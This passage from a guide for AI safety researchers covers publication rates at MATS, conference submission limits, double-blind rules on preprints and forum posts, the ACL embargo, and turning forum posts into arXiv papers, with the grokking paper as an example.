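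Somebody then has to present the paper. AISTATS (the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics), which meets in Montreal in May 2027, expects at least one author to attend in person, with exceptions for travel emergencies and visa problems. MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international, so visas are a concern. Funding may be another, because a PhD student can often ask her department to pay for the trip, but a fellow who left the previous August may have nobody to ask.

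### What MATS fellows have published

MATS has released more data on publications than most programmes. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they evaluated could publish a first-author paper at a top conference. Over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

Many fellows continued into the extension phase, which ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. Fifty applied and 36 got in. They generally felt that the ten-week main programme had given them momentum but left them far from publishable results. MATS surveyed 16 of them towards the end of the extension and 18 about five months afterwards. About 75% had published a conference paper, preprint, blog post or codebase.

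The share of fellows with a conference paper is less clear. In its summary, MATS gives it as 57% of those who had published, or about 43% of the cohort, but later in the report it gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. Both 43% and 57% are well below the mentors' 77%, but the comparison is a little unfair to the mentors because they were judging what fellows could do, and papers submitted to ICLR that October were still under review when the follow-up ended in early December.

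Alumni of the first four MATS programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) had relied more on forum posts. MATS surveyed them in 2024, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post (45%). One respondent said a workshop paper had led directly to a job. Another planned some quick projects but didn't want to write them up, "get some LW upvotes" and see the results forgotten.

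MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* provides newer figures, using a tracker of alumni papers and citations. It is one of 31 analyses in MATS (2026), a collection generated from internal records on 10 May 2026. The collection lists no author, so its figures may not have had the checks an official report would get. The table shows how many fellows had at least one publication in the tracker.

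| Programme | Main phase only | Continued into extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In every cohort, extension fellows were more likely to have published than other fellows. Across all four cohorts, 75% of extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of the others. In the next cohort, only 12 of 87 fellows had published, but they had had about six months to do so, compared with about two years for fellows from summer 2024. Judging a programme by its latest cohort therefore underestimates it.

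The tracker counts publications of any standing. For top conferences, the best available source is an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. Across the first three programmes in the table, 15 of 36 extension fellows (42%) reported a top-tier conference paper, compared with 11 of 27 fellows who did only the main phase (41%). These counts are converted from the percentages MATS gives. The extension may help people finish something without improving their chances at the most selective conferences, but with groups this small, the survey could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points.

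A voluntary survey can overstate how many participants publish. Seven of the ten respondents from the winter 2023–24 programme reported a top-tier paper, which is close to the mentors' forecast. But 63 people took part, and those with a paper to report may have been more likely to reply.

MATS most recently reported 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, or about one publication for every three alumni. This is compatible with the higher rates in the table because several fellows often share a paper.

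### How much of this is the programme's doing

Fellows who continue into an extension differ from those who don't. At MATS, mentors have to endorse fellows for an extension and reviewers assess their work from the main programme, so the most promising projects are more likely to be extended. Some fellows may instead leave for jobs in which they don't publish. The gap in the table therefore doesn't measure how many more papers would appear if MATS gave everyone an extension.

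Selection starts even earlier, when programmes choose among applicants. MATS fitted a model to application data to test how well it separated fellows who later published from those who didn't. Given one random fellow from each group, the model ranked the published fellow higher between 72% and 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are probably too high, since the model was tested on the same small groups of fellows used to fit it. For the two most recent cohorts, reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications contributed most to the model's predictions. Some fellows would probably have published without the programme.

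In a 2024 MATS survey of alumni, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, and 10% said it had come out more than six months sooner. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, objects that the first figure combines two very different answers. She also points out that 30% of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend, and such motivated people might well have entered the field without the programme.

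Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She proposes comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it, which would require no change to how programmes choose people. The main outcome would be whether someone works full-time on AI safety 18 months later, with publication as a secondary outcome.

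Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's executive directors, replied that the programme mainly aims to get talented people into safety work faster and doesn't need to be the only reason they get there. He was more sceptical of a commenter's suggestion to admit fellows at random, because mentors are volunteers and want to choose whom they work with. Another commenter objected that comparing people near the cut-off reveals little about the best few fellows, who may account for most of a programme's impact.

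Researchers could use the same method to study extensions. In 2024, 14 fellows applied for an extension and didn't get one. They had completed the same main programme and wanted to continue, so they would make a better comparison group than everyone who left. Fourteen people are too few to support a conclusion, but several cohorts combined might be enough.

Less evidence is available for other programmes. LASR Labs says NeurIPS accepted half of its spring 2025 papers, which would be about two papers. Thomas-Walters puts its cohorts at 12 to 16 people, which means three to five papers with three or four people in a team. She found no impact report from LASR. Her audit also covered SPAR, the Anthropic Fellows Program and ERA Cambridge, but comparable publication rates for those three don't seem to be public.

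### Limits on submissions from new authors

Fellows who haven't published yet also face new limits on what they can submit. ICLR's 2027 rules limit authors without an eligible reviewer on their team to one paper, and all authors to 20. An eligible reviewer must have at least one accepted paper at any of 25 conferences and journals covering machine learning, language, vision, robotics and AI in general. ICLR checks this against OpenReview profiles, so a mentor's profile needs to list her papers.

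ICLR says it set the limits mainly because the field is gaining newcomers faster than it gains people qualified to review their work, and because AI tools now let people who can't check a paper's claims produce "paper-shaped objects". It says it wants every paper to get a fair review and isn't trying to exclude people based on their academic qualifications.

In 2026, about 20% of ICLR submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Given an overall acceptance rate of 27%, and assuming that it desk-rejected few other papers, the acceptance rate *a* for papers with an author on the committee follows from

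0.8*a* + 0.2 × 0.75 × *a*/2 ≈ 0.27, so *a* ≈ 0.31.

ICLR would then have accepted about 15% of the no-reviewer papers that went to full review, or 12% counting desk rejections. That is still around 450 papers, and ICLR acknowledges that many papers in the group were excellent.

These figures support a limit on bulk submissions better than they support a judgement about new authors. ICLR identified the papers by comparing author lists with the final committee, so the 20% includes papers by experienced researchers who didn't review that year. The new rule would exempt those papers. The 20% also includes both careful work by newcomers and papers that ICLR considers low-quality or AI-generated. The limit would affect the roughly 40% of these papers that had an author who submitted more than one of them.

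Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the 20-paper limit in 2026, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. ICLR introduced the limit partly to stop eligible reviewers from lending their names to newcomers' papers on a large scale, though it admits that the one-paper rule gives them a reason to do so.

AISTATS has stricter limits for 2027. No author may appear on more than 12 submissions. Anyone who hasn't had a paper accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS or AISTATS may appear on only three, and adding a published co-author doesn't change that. For each submission, the team must also nominate one of its authors as a reviewer. The nominee needs at least the research experience of a second-year PhD student and a suitable publication record. AISTATS grants exemptions only in exceptional circumstances, whereas ICLR exempts any team with no qualified author.

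### Three first-time authors with two papers

Suppose the PhD student and the two fellows have never published. They have finished two papers, one about the probe and a shorter one about why it reacts to fictional liars, and all three worked on both. The table shows what they could submit, assuming a published mentor counts as an author only on papers she contributed to.

| Published mentor is an author of | ICLR 2027 | AISTATS 2027 |
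|---|---|---|
| Neither paper | One paper | Probably neither, without an exemption |
| One paper | Both papers | The mentor's paper; the other needs an exemption |
| Both papers | Both papers | Both papers |

Without the mentor, the team has to choose one paper before ICLR's full-paper deadline. If they leave both in, ICLR will desk-reject one at random, possibly the better one. This could also happen by accident if one fellow submits a side project with a friend who is also unpublished. ICLR could then keep the side project and reject the probe paper, leaving the other two authors with nothing under review. Before the deadline, everyone on the team should find out what the others are submitting.

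At ICLR, the mentor needs to be an author of only one of the two papers, because the other can use the team's single place. At AISTATS, her main contribution is being available as a reviewer. The three-paper limit doesn't affect a team with two papers, but it could affect a fellow who has joined several projects.

The mentor's publication record also affects whether a paper can be exempt from ICLR's limit. A nonprofit researcher who writes only forum posts can't exempt a paper, even if he is well known among safety researchers. Most university supervisors in machine learning can, so a safety organization has a practical reason to involve one early, while there is still research for her to do. A mentor's earlier paper in a language or vision venue would count at ICLR but wouldn't lift the three-paper limit at AISTATS.

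AISTATS papers are due on 6 October, which would give the June team 11 days more than ICLR's deadline of 25 September. But AISTATS announces decisions on 20 January, six days after ICML's abstract deadline, and forbids authors from having the same paper under review at another conference in the meantime. A rejected paper would probably have to wait for the NeurIPS deadline in the spring.

### Extension, handover or preprint

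A funded extension keeps the people who know the work on the project. MATS now offers extension fellows $7,680 a month for six to 12 months, so six months of stipends for two fellows costs $92,160. For the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS also advertises $8,000 a month for computing. If the June team's extension starts on 7 September, it will cover the ICLR submission, the rebuttal and probably the camera-ready version, but not the conference.

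More time doesn't guarantee a better paper. In 2024, a third of extension fellows produced work that fell below their expectations, a third met them and a third exceeded them. Some felt isolated without the main programme's busy schedule. MATS concluded that many would benefit from planning around conference deadlines. Fellows also have to spend some of the extension looking for a job, as three of the 18 who answered the follow-up were out of work five months after it ended.

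Having a university student finish the paper can cost less, since she may already have a desk, a supervisor and access to computers. She also gets credit for writing it, unlike a fellow who has moved to a company. The PhD student in this project knows the experiments and is already an author, so the handover should be fairly easy. A student who joined in September would have to learn someone else's code before adding anything, and would have less than a month before ICLR's abstract deadline to earn a place on the author list. MATS describes a case where new fellows extended an earlier fellow's research without knowing about it. An early introduction to that fellow could have saved them several weeks.

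Fellows sometimes finish the work as university students. In the 2024 follow-up, 22% of respondents were pursuing a PhD, and an alumnus in a separate survey that year had returned to Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another alumnus, however, wrote that leaving for a while to do unrelated work had slightly strained relations with their PhD supervisor.

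The team could instead post a preprint and stop there. This would suit the nonprofit researcher, who wants companies to see the result soon, and nobody would have to answer reviewers in November. But a preprint wouldn't make the fellows eligible reviewers, so they would still face ICLR's limit next time, and the PhD student wouldn't get the acceptance she needs. She could submit the paper later if the others agree and she can still run the code, but she would have to compare it with work released in the meantime.

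I'd favour handing the June team's project to the PhD student, with the fellows staying on as authors and answering questions when they can. An extension makes more sense if important experiments are missing and only the fellows know how to run them. If nobody can promise two free weeks for the rebuttal, the team should write a careful preprint, state which experiments were not run, and leave ICLR for another year.

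## Posting results publicly before double-blind review

The nonprofit researcher on the June project wants to publish a signed forum post in late August, while companies still use the model the team tested. The PhD student plans to submit the paper to ICLR in September and worries that a post with her name on it will break double-blind review. The post won't break double-blind review as long as her manuscript doesn't mention it.

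Anonymous manuscripts, unknown authors and unpublished results are easy to confuse. A manuscript is anonymous if neither it nor anything it links to identifies the authors. An author is unknown if the reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. A result is unpublished if the team hasn't released it anywhere. An anonymous manuscript can report a result that thousands of people have already read online, and a reviewer can sometimes recognize authors from their topic or writing even if the team has released nothing. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) describe a survey at three double-blind conferences in which reviewers made no guess about the authors in at least 70% of reviews. When they did guess, they usually got at least one author right.

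NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR require the submitted manuscript to be anonymous, but they do not require the authors' identities to be unknown. They also allow submissions of results that have already been published, unless the earlier publication was archival. NeurIPS and ICML restrict publicity and tell reviewers not to try to identify the authors.

### Current rules on preprints and publicity

NeurIPS has the most explicit rules on preprints. Under its 2026 rules, posting a non-anonymous version of a paper on arXiv, another online repository, a personal website or social media is not grounds for rejection. The public version should not say that it is under review at NeurIPS, and the authors don't have to cite it in their submission. Reviewers are not allowed to try to find out who the authors are, but coming across a preprint by chance does not create a conflict of interest.

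NeurIPS also warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under submission may count as a violation. It doesn't define the term, though it explains that it wants authors to be able to put a public date on their work and share it promptly without undermining anonymous review. One announcement seems compatible with that aim, but a campaign designed to reach everyone in the subfield probably isn't.

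In 2026, ICML allowed authors to post their work on preprint servers and give talks about it during review, but not to advertise it as an ICML submission in talks or on social media. The manuscript could not refer to an online version that named its authors. Under ICML's author instructions, the existence of outside material, such as a technical report on the internet, is not a breach, even though reviewers may be able to work out from it who wrote the paper.

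The ICLR 2027 author guidelines do not mention advertising or social media. Authors may have a nearly identical paper on arXiv as long as the submission doesn't refer to it explicitly. During the discussion period, anyone with an OpenReview account can also comment publicly on a submission under their own name. A forum reader who recognizes the work could link to the signed post in a comment, perhaps meaning to help.

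None of these rules mentions forum posts, so authors have to infer how they apply. A LessWrong post resembles the personal websites and social media that NeurIPS lists. ICML's permission covers preprint servers, and although LessWrong isn't one, a post there is the kind of outside material that ICML tolerates. ICLR's closest wording, "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)", fits a forum well, although it comes from the rule on dual submission. It would be odd for a conference to accept a complete signed paper on arXiv and punish a shorter account on a forum. A team that wants certainty can ask the programme chairs.

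Conferences in neighbouring fields may be stricter. When Rastogi and colleagues wrote, the computer vision conference CVPR banned authors from promoting submissions on social media during review, and the networking conference INFOCOM banned preprints until acceptance.

### Six hard cases

The table shows how each conference's rules apply to situations a joint project could easily face. Where the rules don't mention a situation, the verdict is an inference, and programme chairs could decide otherwise.

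| Case | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 | ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed LessWrong post appears two months before submission | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| The manuscript links to that post as the authors' own | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A code repository bears a mentor's name | Breach if the submission links to it | Breach if the submission links to it | Breach if the submission links to it |
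| A promotional thread appears during review | Breach if aggressive | Breach if it presents the work as an ICML submission | No breach |
| A reviewer has commented on the post | The reviewer may continue | The reviewer may continue | The reviewer may probably continue |
| The project described in the paper identifies its organization | Breach if the text identifies the authors | Breach, even if the text identifies them only indirectly | Breach if the text identifies the authors, with some tolerance for indirect clues |

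The LessWrong post can go up at any time, because none of the three conferences has a period in which authors must stay silent. A team that held such a post back until the NeurIPS 2026 decision would have waited unnecessarily from early March to 24 September. The post shouldn't announce where the paper is going, though. ICML's ban on advertising a submission begins when the authors submit, but a sentence such as "we plan to send this to ICML" would still be online during review, so the authors should delete it before submitting.

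Linking to the post from the manuscript is a mistake at all three conferences. ICML and ICLR tell authors not to refer to the public version, and NeurIPS desk-rejects papers whose linked material identifies the authors. An earlier post about a different result is harder to classify. For example, the paper might build on a post by one of the fellows about the probe's reaction to fictional liars. All three conferences let authors cite their own earlier work in the third person, so the paper could cite the fellow by name but couldn't call the post "our earlier work".

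A mentor's public code repository does no harm if the submission doesn't lead to it. ICML may desk-reject a paper that links to a repository showing an author's GitHub username. A mentor's name can identify the group even if she isn't an author, so the team should remove it too, along with any licence files, which ICML tells authors to take out. ICML accepts anonymous GitHub repositories if the authors don't change the branch after the deadline. ICLR authors can also wait until the discussion period and send a link to an anonymous repository to the reviewers and area chairs alone, which could help if a company partner doesn't want the code to be public.

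Suppose the nonprofit's communications officer writes a long thread in October calling the paper a breakthrough. ICLR's author guidelines don't forbid it. ICML would object only if the officer identified the paper as an ICML submission. NeurIPS would have to judge how aggressively the nonprofit was promoting the paper, and a second thread and a newsletter would weaken the nonprofit's case. If the publicity broke a conference's rules, the conference would reject the student's paper, even though the officer isn't an author and may never have read the rules. Before submitting, the authors should tell the officer what the nonprofit can't say publicly.

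A reviewer who commented on the forum post already knows who the authors are. NeurIPS doesn't treat this as a conflict of interest, and ICML accepts that reviewers may have already seen a signed version of a paper they are assigned. ICLR's author guidelines don't cover this, but if ICLR allows preprints, some reviewers will have read them. A reviewer who argued with the authors at length should still tell the area chair. A recent co-author or close friend would have a conflict regardless of the post.

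Reviewers can lose their anonymity too. If a review repeats an unusual objection that somebody made under the post, the authors may guess who wrote the review. They should keep the guess to themselves. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* page forbids authors from trying to identify their reviewers, and ICML can desk-reject all of an author's submissions for doing so.

The last case is difficult because sometimes only one safety organization could have run an experiment. For example, the nonprofit may be the only outside group with access to a company's unreleased model. If the paper names the nonprofit as the authors' employer, it breaks all three sets of rules. If it describes the model but not how the authors got access, it is probably acceptable at NeurIPS and ICLR. ICLR lets authors name a competition they won and give their ranking, even though the public leaderboard could identify them, and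 advises reviewers not to look at the leaderboard.

ICML is riskier because it rejects papers that reveal their authors "explicitly or implicitly". It permits identification that depends on outside knowledge, and the team could argue that a reviewer would need such knowledge to identify the nonprofit, but the programme chairs might not agree. In any case, the team should leave out acknowledgements of a mentorship programme or funder until the paper is accepted.

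### How many reviewers search for papers

Rastogi and colleagues studied two double-blind conferences in 2021. ICML had 5,361 submissions and 4,699 reviewers, while the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) had 498 submissions and 190 reviewers. After reviewers submitted their first reviews, they received an anonymous survey on whether they had searched the internet for any of their assigned papers. Finding a paper by accident while looking for related work didn't count.

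At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said they had searched online for a paper they were assigned to review, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC. The study's abstract describes this as more than a third of reviewers, but only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered. The true share at ICML could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others searched, to 90%, if all of them did. At EC, where 51% answered, the range is 22% to 71%.

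Rastogi and colleagues suspect their figures are too low, because reviewers who had deliberately looked for the authors may have been less willing to reply. But a reviewer who looked up only one of several papers still counted as a searcher, so the share of papers looked up may be well below a third. Neither conference had a clear policy on searching at the time. ICML and NeurIPS now tell reviewers not to do it, though ICML admits it can't enforce this.

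The study also tested whether preprints from prestigious institutions reach more people. It measured visibility by how often reviewers in a paper's area had seen it outside the review process. ICML reviewers had to say whether they had seen the papers they were reviewing, while EC reviewers answered a voluntary survey about papers they weren't reviewing. Each paper took the rank of its authors' best-ranked institution, so a paper by two unknown fellows and a professor at a leading university would have counted as prestigious.

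A paper that has been online for longer has had more time to find readers. To allow for this, Rastogi and colleagues sorted responses by how long the paper had been online: less than 90 days, 90 days to a year, or more than a year. They calculated the correlation between rank and visibility in each group and averaged the results, weighting them by the number of responses. For ICML, the calculation was roughly

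(3,799 × 0.04 + 3,228 × 0.10 + 567 × 0.03) / 7,594 ≈ 0.06.

This correlation is very weak on a scale from −1 to 1, but with so many responses it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers had seen papers from the top ten ranks 10.9% of the time, compared with 7.2% for other papers. EC had a similar correlation of 0.05, and reviewers there had seen papers from the top ten ranks 21.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for the rest. With only 449 responses, the EC result was not statistically significant. Prestige may not be the cause, since leading institutions may work on more fashionable topics.

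These results are weak evidence about safety forums. For ICML, the researchers checked only whether a paper was on arXiv, so they would have counted a result posted only on LessWrong as not online. They didn't record which site a reviewer had read. For ICML, they ranked institutions by the number of papers each had at the previous year's conference. That ranking can't measure reputation on a forum, where an independent researcher may be better known than a professor.

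Overall visibility was 20.5% at EC and 8.4% at ICML, possibly because EC's research community is smaller and more close-knit. Reviewers in a small safety field could recognize even more papers, since many of them may read the same forum. This is a guess, and testing it would require asking them.

### The ACL embargo

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, used to restrict when authors could post signed preprints. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) reports that two of the field's conferences asked authors not to post their submissions in 2013 and 2014, but two others explicitly allowed it in 2015 and 2016. According to ACL's *New Policies for Submission, Review and Citation*, a working group then wrote a common policy based on a survey of members and a discussion at a meeting in Vancouver. The policy took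 effect in 2018.

ACL barred authors from posting a signed version of their paper, or updating one already online, from one month before a submission deadline until the decision, and it rejected papers that broke this rule. Authors could post earlier, but they had to declare the preprint when they submitted and were not supposed to publicize it further. The ban on updates was meant to stop authors from posting a placeholder early and filling it in later. ACL's definition of a preprint covered any unrefereed paper online, so a forum post with a full account of the result would probably have counted. A signed post two months before the deadline would have been allowed, but its authors would have had only a month before the ban began to correct any mistakes readers pointed out.

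The embargo seems to have kept preprints fairly uncommon. ACL (2023) found preprints for 13.8% of the papers submitted directly to that year's conference. Reviewers identified 49% of these, and gave papers with preprints higher scores. Better papers may be more likely to appear early, but scores were also higher, by a smaller margin, when reviewers only believed they had guessed the authors from the text. ACL concluded that social effects explained at least part of the difference.

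Critics argued that the embargo hurt early-career researchers most, because they couldn't promote their work and might see a similar paper appear while theirs was still under embargo. In September 2023, ACL surveyed its members about two proposed changes (*Survey on Anonymity Period Policy*, 2023). On 12 January 2024, it adopted a working group's recommendations, ending the embargo for later deadlines (ACL, 2024). Pranav and colleagues date the repeal to February, when it took effect.

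Authors can now post and discuss their work at any time, although they must declare preprints that name them when they submit. Publicity may still put them at a disadvantage. The association's shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, gives priority to reviews by people who don't know who the authors are, and it warns that sharing a paper widely will make such reviewers harder to find. ACL also asks reviewers to disclose what they already know about a submission, and its conferences planned awards for work that authors had not publicized.

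### What happened after the repeal

Pranav and colleagues, in a study published in the ACL's *Findings* series, examined 46,923 papers from ACL venues. The share with a preprint online before the submission deadline rose from 19.9% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2025. In 2019, the 50 institutions with the most publications and those ranked below 250 had almost the same preprint rate, at just under 8%. By 2025, the rates were 52.2% and 35.8%. The embargo therefore appears to have limited early posting, and the most productive institutions made more use of the freedom to post.

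The study also analysed 1,923 reviews of accepted papers, written between late 2023 and mid-2025. When reviewers said they knew who the authors were, papers from the top 50 institutions scored 3.47 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.21 when they didn't. Scores for papers from other institutions did not differ significantly. Papers from the top 50 also scored higher when a preprint was available during review, averaging 3.25 compared with 3.05 when one wasn't.

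Pranav and colleagues argue that looking only at accepted papers controls for quality, so the differences reflect how reviewers behave. That claim is too strong, because accepted papers still vary in quality and reviewers may be more likely to know who wrote the best ones. Because the study leaves out rejected papers, it also can't show whether recognition changed any decisions. The data came only from authors and reviewers who agreed to share their reviews.

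The study's conclusion that the embargo failed to protect underrepresented researchers depends largely on a survey of 75 people and interviews with 14 of them. Of those surveyed, 76% agreed that preprints give authors at well-resourced institutions more of an advantage, but only 20% thought that unrestricted preprinting affected whether their own papers were accepted. Several interviewees cared more about conference costs, mentoring and the quality of reviews. These views help explain why few people missed the embargo, but they can't show how reviewers would have treated the same papers under it. Most of the reviews in the study were also written after the repeal.

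### Whether to post early

For the June team, posting in August would get the result to companies months before ICLR's decision. Readers could also point out a missing baseline before the submission deadline, whereas ICLR's reviewers won't comment until weeks after it. The fellows could show the post to employers. One graduate student at a less prominent institution told Pranav and colleagues that the ACL embargo had reinforced "academic isolation", since researchers need visibility to find collaborators.

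The main objection is that early posting may help groups that reviewers already admire. The ACL data support this concern, but the ICML data don't clearly support it. At ICML 2021, the correlation between an institution's rank and acceptance was 0.11 for papers that were online during review and 0.16 for papers that weren't. If prestige influenced reviewers mainly through preprints, the first correlation should have been higher than the second. However, authors chose which papers to post, so differences between the two groups of papers could hide such an effect.

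Being recognized could also hurt a group. Krueger has observed that some academics dismiss LessWrong members as overconfident amateurs, and a reviewer who first saw a paper there might react the same way. A sympathetic reviewer might instead be too lenient. In the ACL data, papers from the countries with the fewest publications scored slightly lower when a preprint was available (3.06 compared with 3.25), but the difference was far from statistically significant. No comparable measurement exists for papers that began as forum posts.

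The June team should probably post in August. ICLR allows it, and the result will lose much of its practical value if the company replaces the model in October. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that conferences consider requiring a different title and a reworded abstract for the submitted version, which would make the public version harder to find. The team can do this voluntarily, and a forum post usually needs a different title anyway. The team could also hold most of its publicity until after the decision.

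Waiting to post makes more sense if the authors are little known and expect reviewers to be hostile to their subject. The nonprofit researcher could email the finding to the companies' safety teams in August and publish the post in December. The companies would still get the result in time, but the fellows would have nothing public to show employers that autumn.

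## Publishing one result as both a forum post and a paper

The June team can publish its result both as the forum post the nonprofit researcher needs and as the paper the PhD student needs. The anonymity rules allow this dual publication. Writing the second version still takes work, and people who have done it give very different estimates of how much.

### Dual submission and thin slicing

The ban on dual submission covers only archival venues. A forum post isn't archival, so a team can post its result and submit it to a conference on the same day.

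Thin slicing means splitting one result into several papers with little in each. NeurIPS uses the term for submitting two or more very similar papers to it in the hope that one gets in. It treats any other archival submission by an overlapping group of authors as prior work, and it may reject both papers if publishing one would make the other too incremental. The student and the two fellows could have this problem with their papers on the probe and on its reaction to fictional liars if the second mostly reuses the first one's experiments. Two forum posts on the same subjects would not cause this problem, nor would turning a series of five posts into a single paper.

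### Which version to release first

If the team publishes the post first, readers' comments can improve the paper, and the result has a public date right away. But the earliest readers see the weakest version, and some will keep citing it after the paper corrects it.

If the paper comes first, the post can be a short summary with a link. This suits a team worried about mistakes, but forum comments then arrive after the submission. The nonprofit also has to wait a few weeks for the post if the team holds it until there is a preprint, or months if the team holds it until acceptance.

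If researchers release both at once, they can say in the post which version to cite, so citations are less likely to be split between the two. But any mistake will then be in both versions from the first day.

Authors can correct a forum post in minutes. To correct an arXiv paper, they upload a replacement, and the old version stays online. Replacements have a separate limit from arXiv's new limit of two papers a month. They are limited to one a week, and only after a paper's fifth version. The conference copy is harder to correct because NeurIPS allows only minor changes, and only for a short time after the meeting. One person should keep a list of corrections and make each one in all three copies.

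If the June team publishes its post in late August, it would probably do best to release the preprint in late September, after addressing readers' comments. It could then add a line to the post asking people to cite the preprint.

### The argument for putting posts on arXiv

In 2022, a LessWrong post argued that many posts there and on the Alignment Forum could easily be on arXiv as well. Google Scholar would then list them, people who follow arXiv through newsletters would see them, and machine learning researchers would find them easier to cite. They could also accumulate visible citations, which attract more readers and so more citations. The argument applied only to research that people outside the forum might want to read, which excluded most LessWrong posts. A conference would bring even more readers, but arXiv would take much less work. The post estimated that submission would take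 under an hour if everything went well.

One commenter doubted that this would achieve much, since anyone who searches for an AI safety topic already finds LessWrong near the top of the results, and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. But a former research consultant, who used to summarize evidence for decision makers in industry and government, said they almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories didn't index. Even a good forum post would have had almost no chance of reaching those clients.

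The one-hour estimate assumes the paper already exists. People who had converted forum work into papers, or tried to, reported that it took much more effort.

| Work | Effort on the original | Effort on the conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of the ways Goodhart's law operates (a measure stops being useful once people aim at it) | Well under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours, shared by several people | On arXiv, with 57 citations by 2022 |
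| Essay on why people work on agent foundations, the theory of how ideal agents reason | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours by one author and 20 to 60 by the other | On arXiv, with less attention |
| Summary report of a project that modelled arguments about AI risk | At least 1,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of paid editing, about $2,000 | On arXiv |
| Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking | Not reported | About $200 for someone to put it into LaTeX, the typesetting system that arXiv prefers | arXiv rejected it |

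The figures are recollections, except for the 89 hours, which were logged. Converting the agent foundations essay took more than five times as long as writing the post, although most of the thinking had happened earlier, during another project. David Manheim, who worked on the first three papers in the table, thought that much of the conversion time on this one had improved it by adding text, figures and citations. He saw no such value in making the style more scholarly or struggling with margins and diagram software. Neither author estimated how much time went to each kind of work.

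The extra hours on the Goodhart paper also went into points where Manheim disagreed with Scott Garrabrant's original post. A joint project could benefit in the same way, since turning a post into a paper gives a sceptical co-author a good reason to raise objections.

The estimates are also old, and a language model can now do most of the typesetting. Someone still needs to check the useful part of the work, such as finding earlier research. arXiv issues suspensions for unchecked model output, including invented references. CERN Courier also mentions notes that the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers.

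### Moderation and posts that don't suit a paper

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, supported putting the best forum work on arXiv but wanted a high bar. As a rule of thumb, he thought that work that took less than 300 hours probably shouldn't go there, and that a person's first research project usually wouldn't be good enough. The agent foundations paper took well under 300 hours in total, so arXiv's own bar is evidently lower. Two fellows working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would put in 960 hours in total, well above his threshold, but hours are a poor measure of a result's quality.

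Commenters disagreed about arXiv's moderators. One said the moderators took weeks, gave no reasons, allowed no appeals and especially disliked independent researchers without a doctorate. Manheim had submitted papers without an affiliation and never had a problem, even with one he now considers poorly researched. arXiv currently allows appeals, but it may first ask for acceptance by a conventional journal, and it gives no feedback with its decision.

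Steven Byrnes, who had preferred posts to papers in the argument over *Publish or perish*, paid someone to turn his long series of posts on brain-like AI into a PDF. arXiv rejected it without saying why. He guessed that the reason might be the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. He put the PDF on another repository, OSF, and thought that was fine. arXiv asks for a sufficiently neutral tone and a scholarly form, so an author who wants to keep a casual tone may be better off leaving the work on the forum.

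A careless submission can also lead to closer scrutiny of the next one, which arXiv warns people to expect after it has delayed or declined their work.

### The grokking result in two versions

Nanda's result on grokking shows what can change between a post and a paper. Grokking is a puzzling phenomenon in which a small neural network memorizes its training examples but fails on new ones, then much later starts getting the new ones right. Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied a network that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They found that it represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them using trigonometry.

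Their forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, appeared in August 2022. In it they described the mechanism and also linked grokking to phase changes, in which a network acquires an ability fairly suddenly. They examined similar changes in other small tasks, speculated that they might be common in larger models, and discussed what this could mean for alignment. Readers could check the analysis in an accompanying code notebook.

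Nanda first sent arXiv a PDF printed from the web page. The moderators rejected it as a blog post, which arXiv doesn't accept. According to Hendrycks, one moderator had liked the analysis, so the formatting seemed to be the problem. But arXiv also rejected the LaTeX version, without explanation. Nanda took this as evidence against the idea that putting posts on arXiv was easy.

The version that succeeded, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, was a different piece of writing. It had three more authors, including Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley. ICLR accepted it for its 2023 conference, and it is also on arXiv. The paper uses modular addition as a case study to argue a narrower point, that grokking only looks sudden. The network builds the general method gradually and later removes what it had memorized. To support this, the authors track measures that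 change steadily during training and remove parts of the network's computation to confirm that it relies on the ones they identified.

The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the post might mainly remember the phase changes, while someone who read only the paper would remember gradual progress. Within days of its release, the post had given safety researchers broad speculation and code to experiment with. The paper gave machine learning researchers a claim they could test and cite, but left out much of what had excited the safety researchers. ICLR's deadline that autumn was about six weeks after the post, so readers' comments could have helped with the paper, but it isn't clear how much they did.

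### What arXiv's current rules mean for safety researchers

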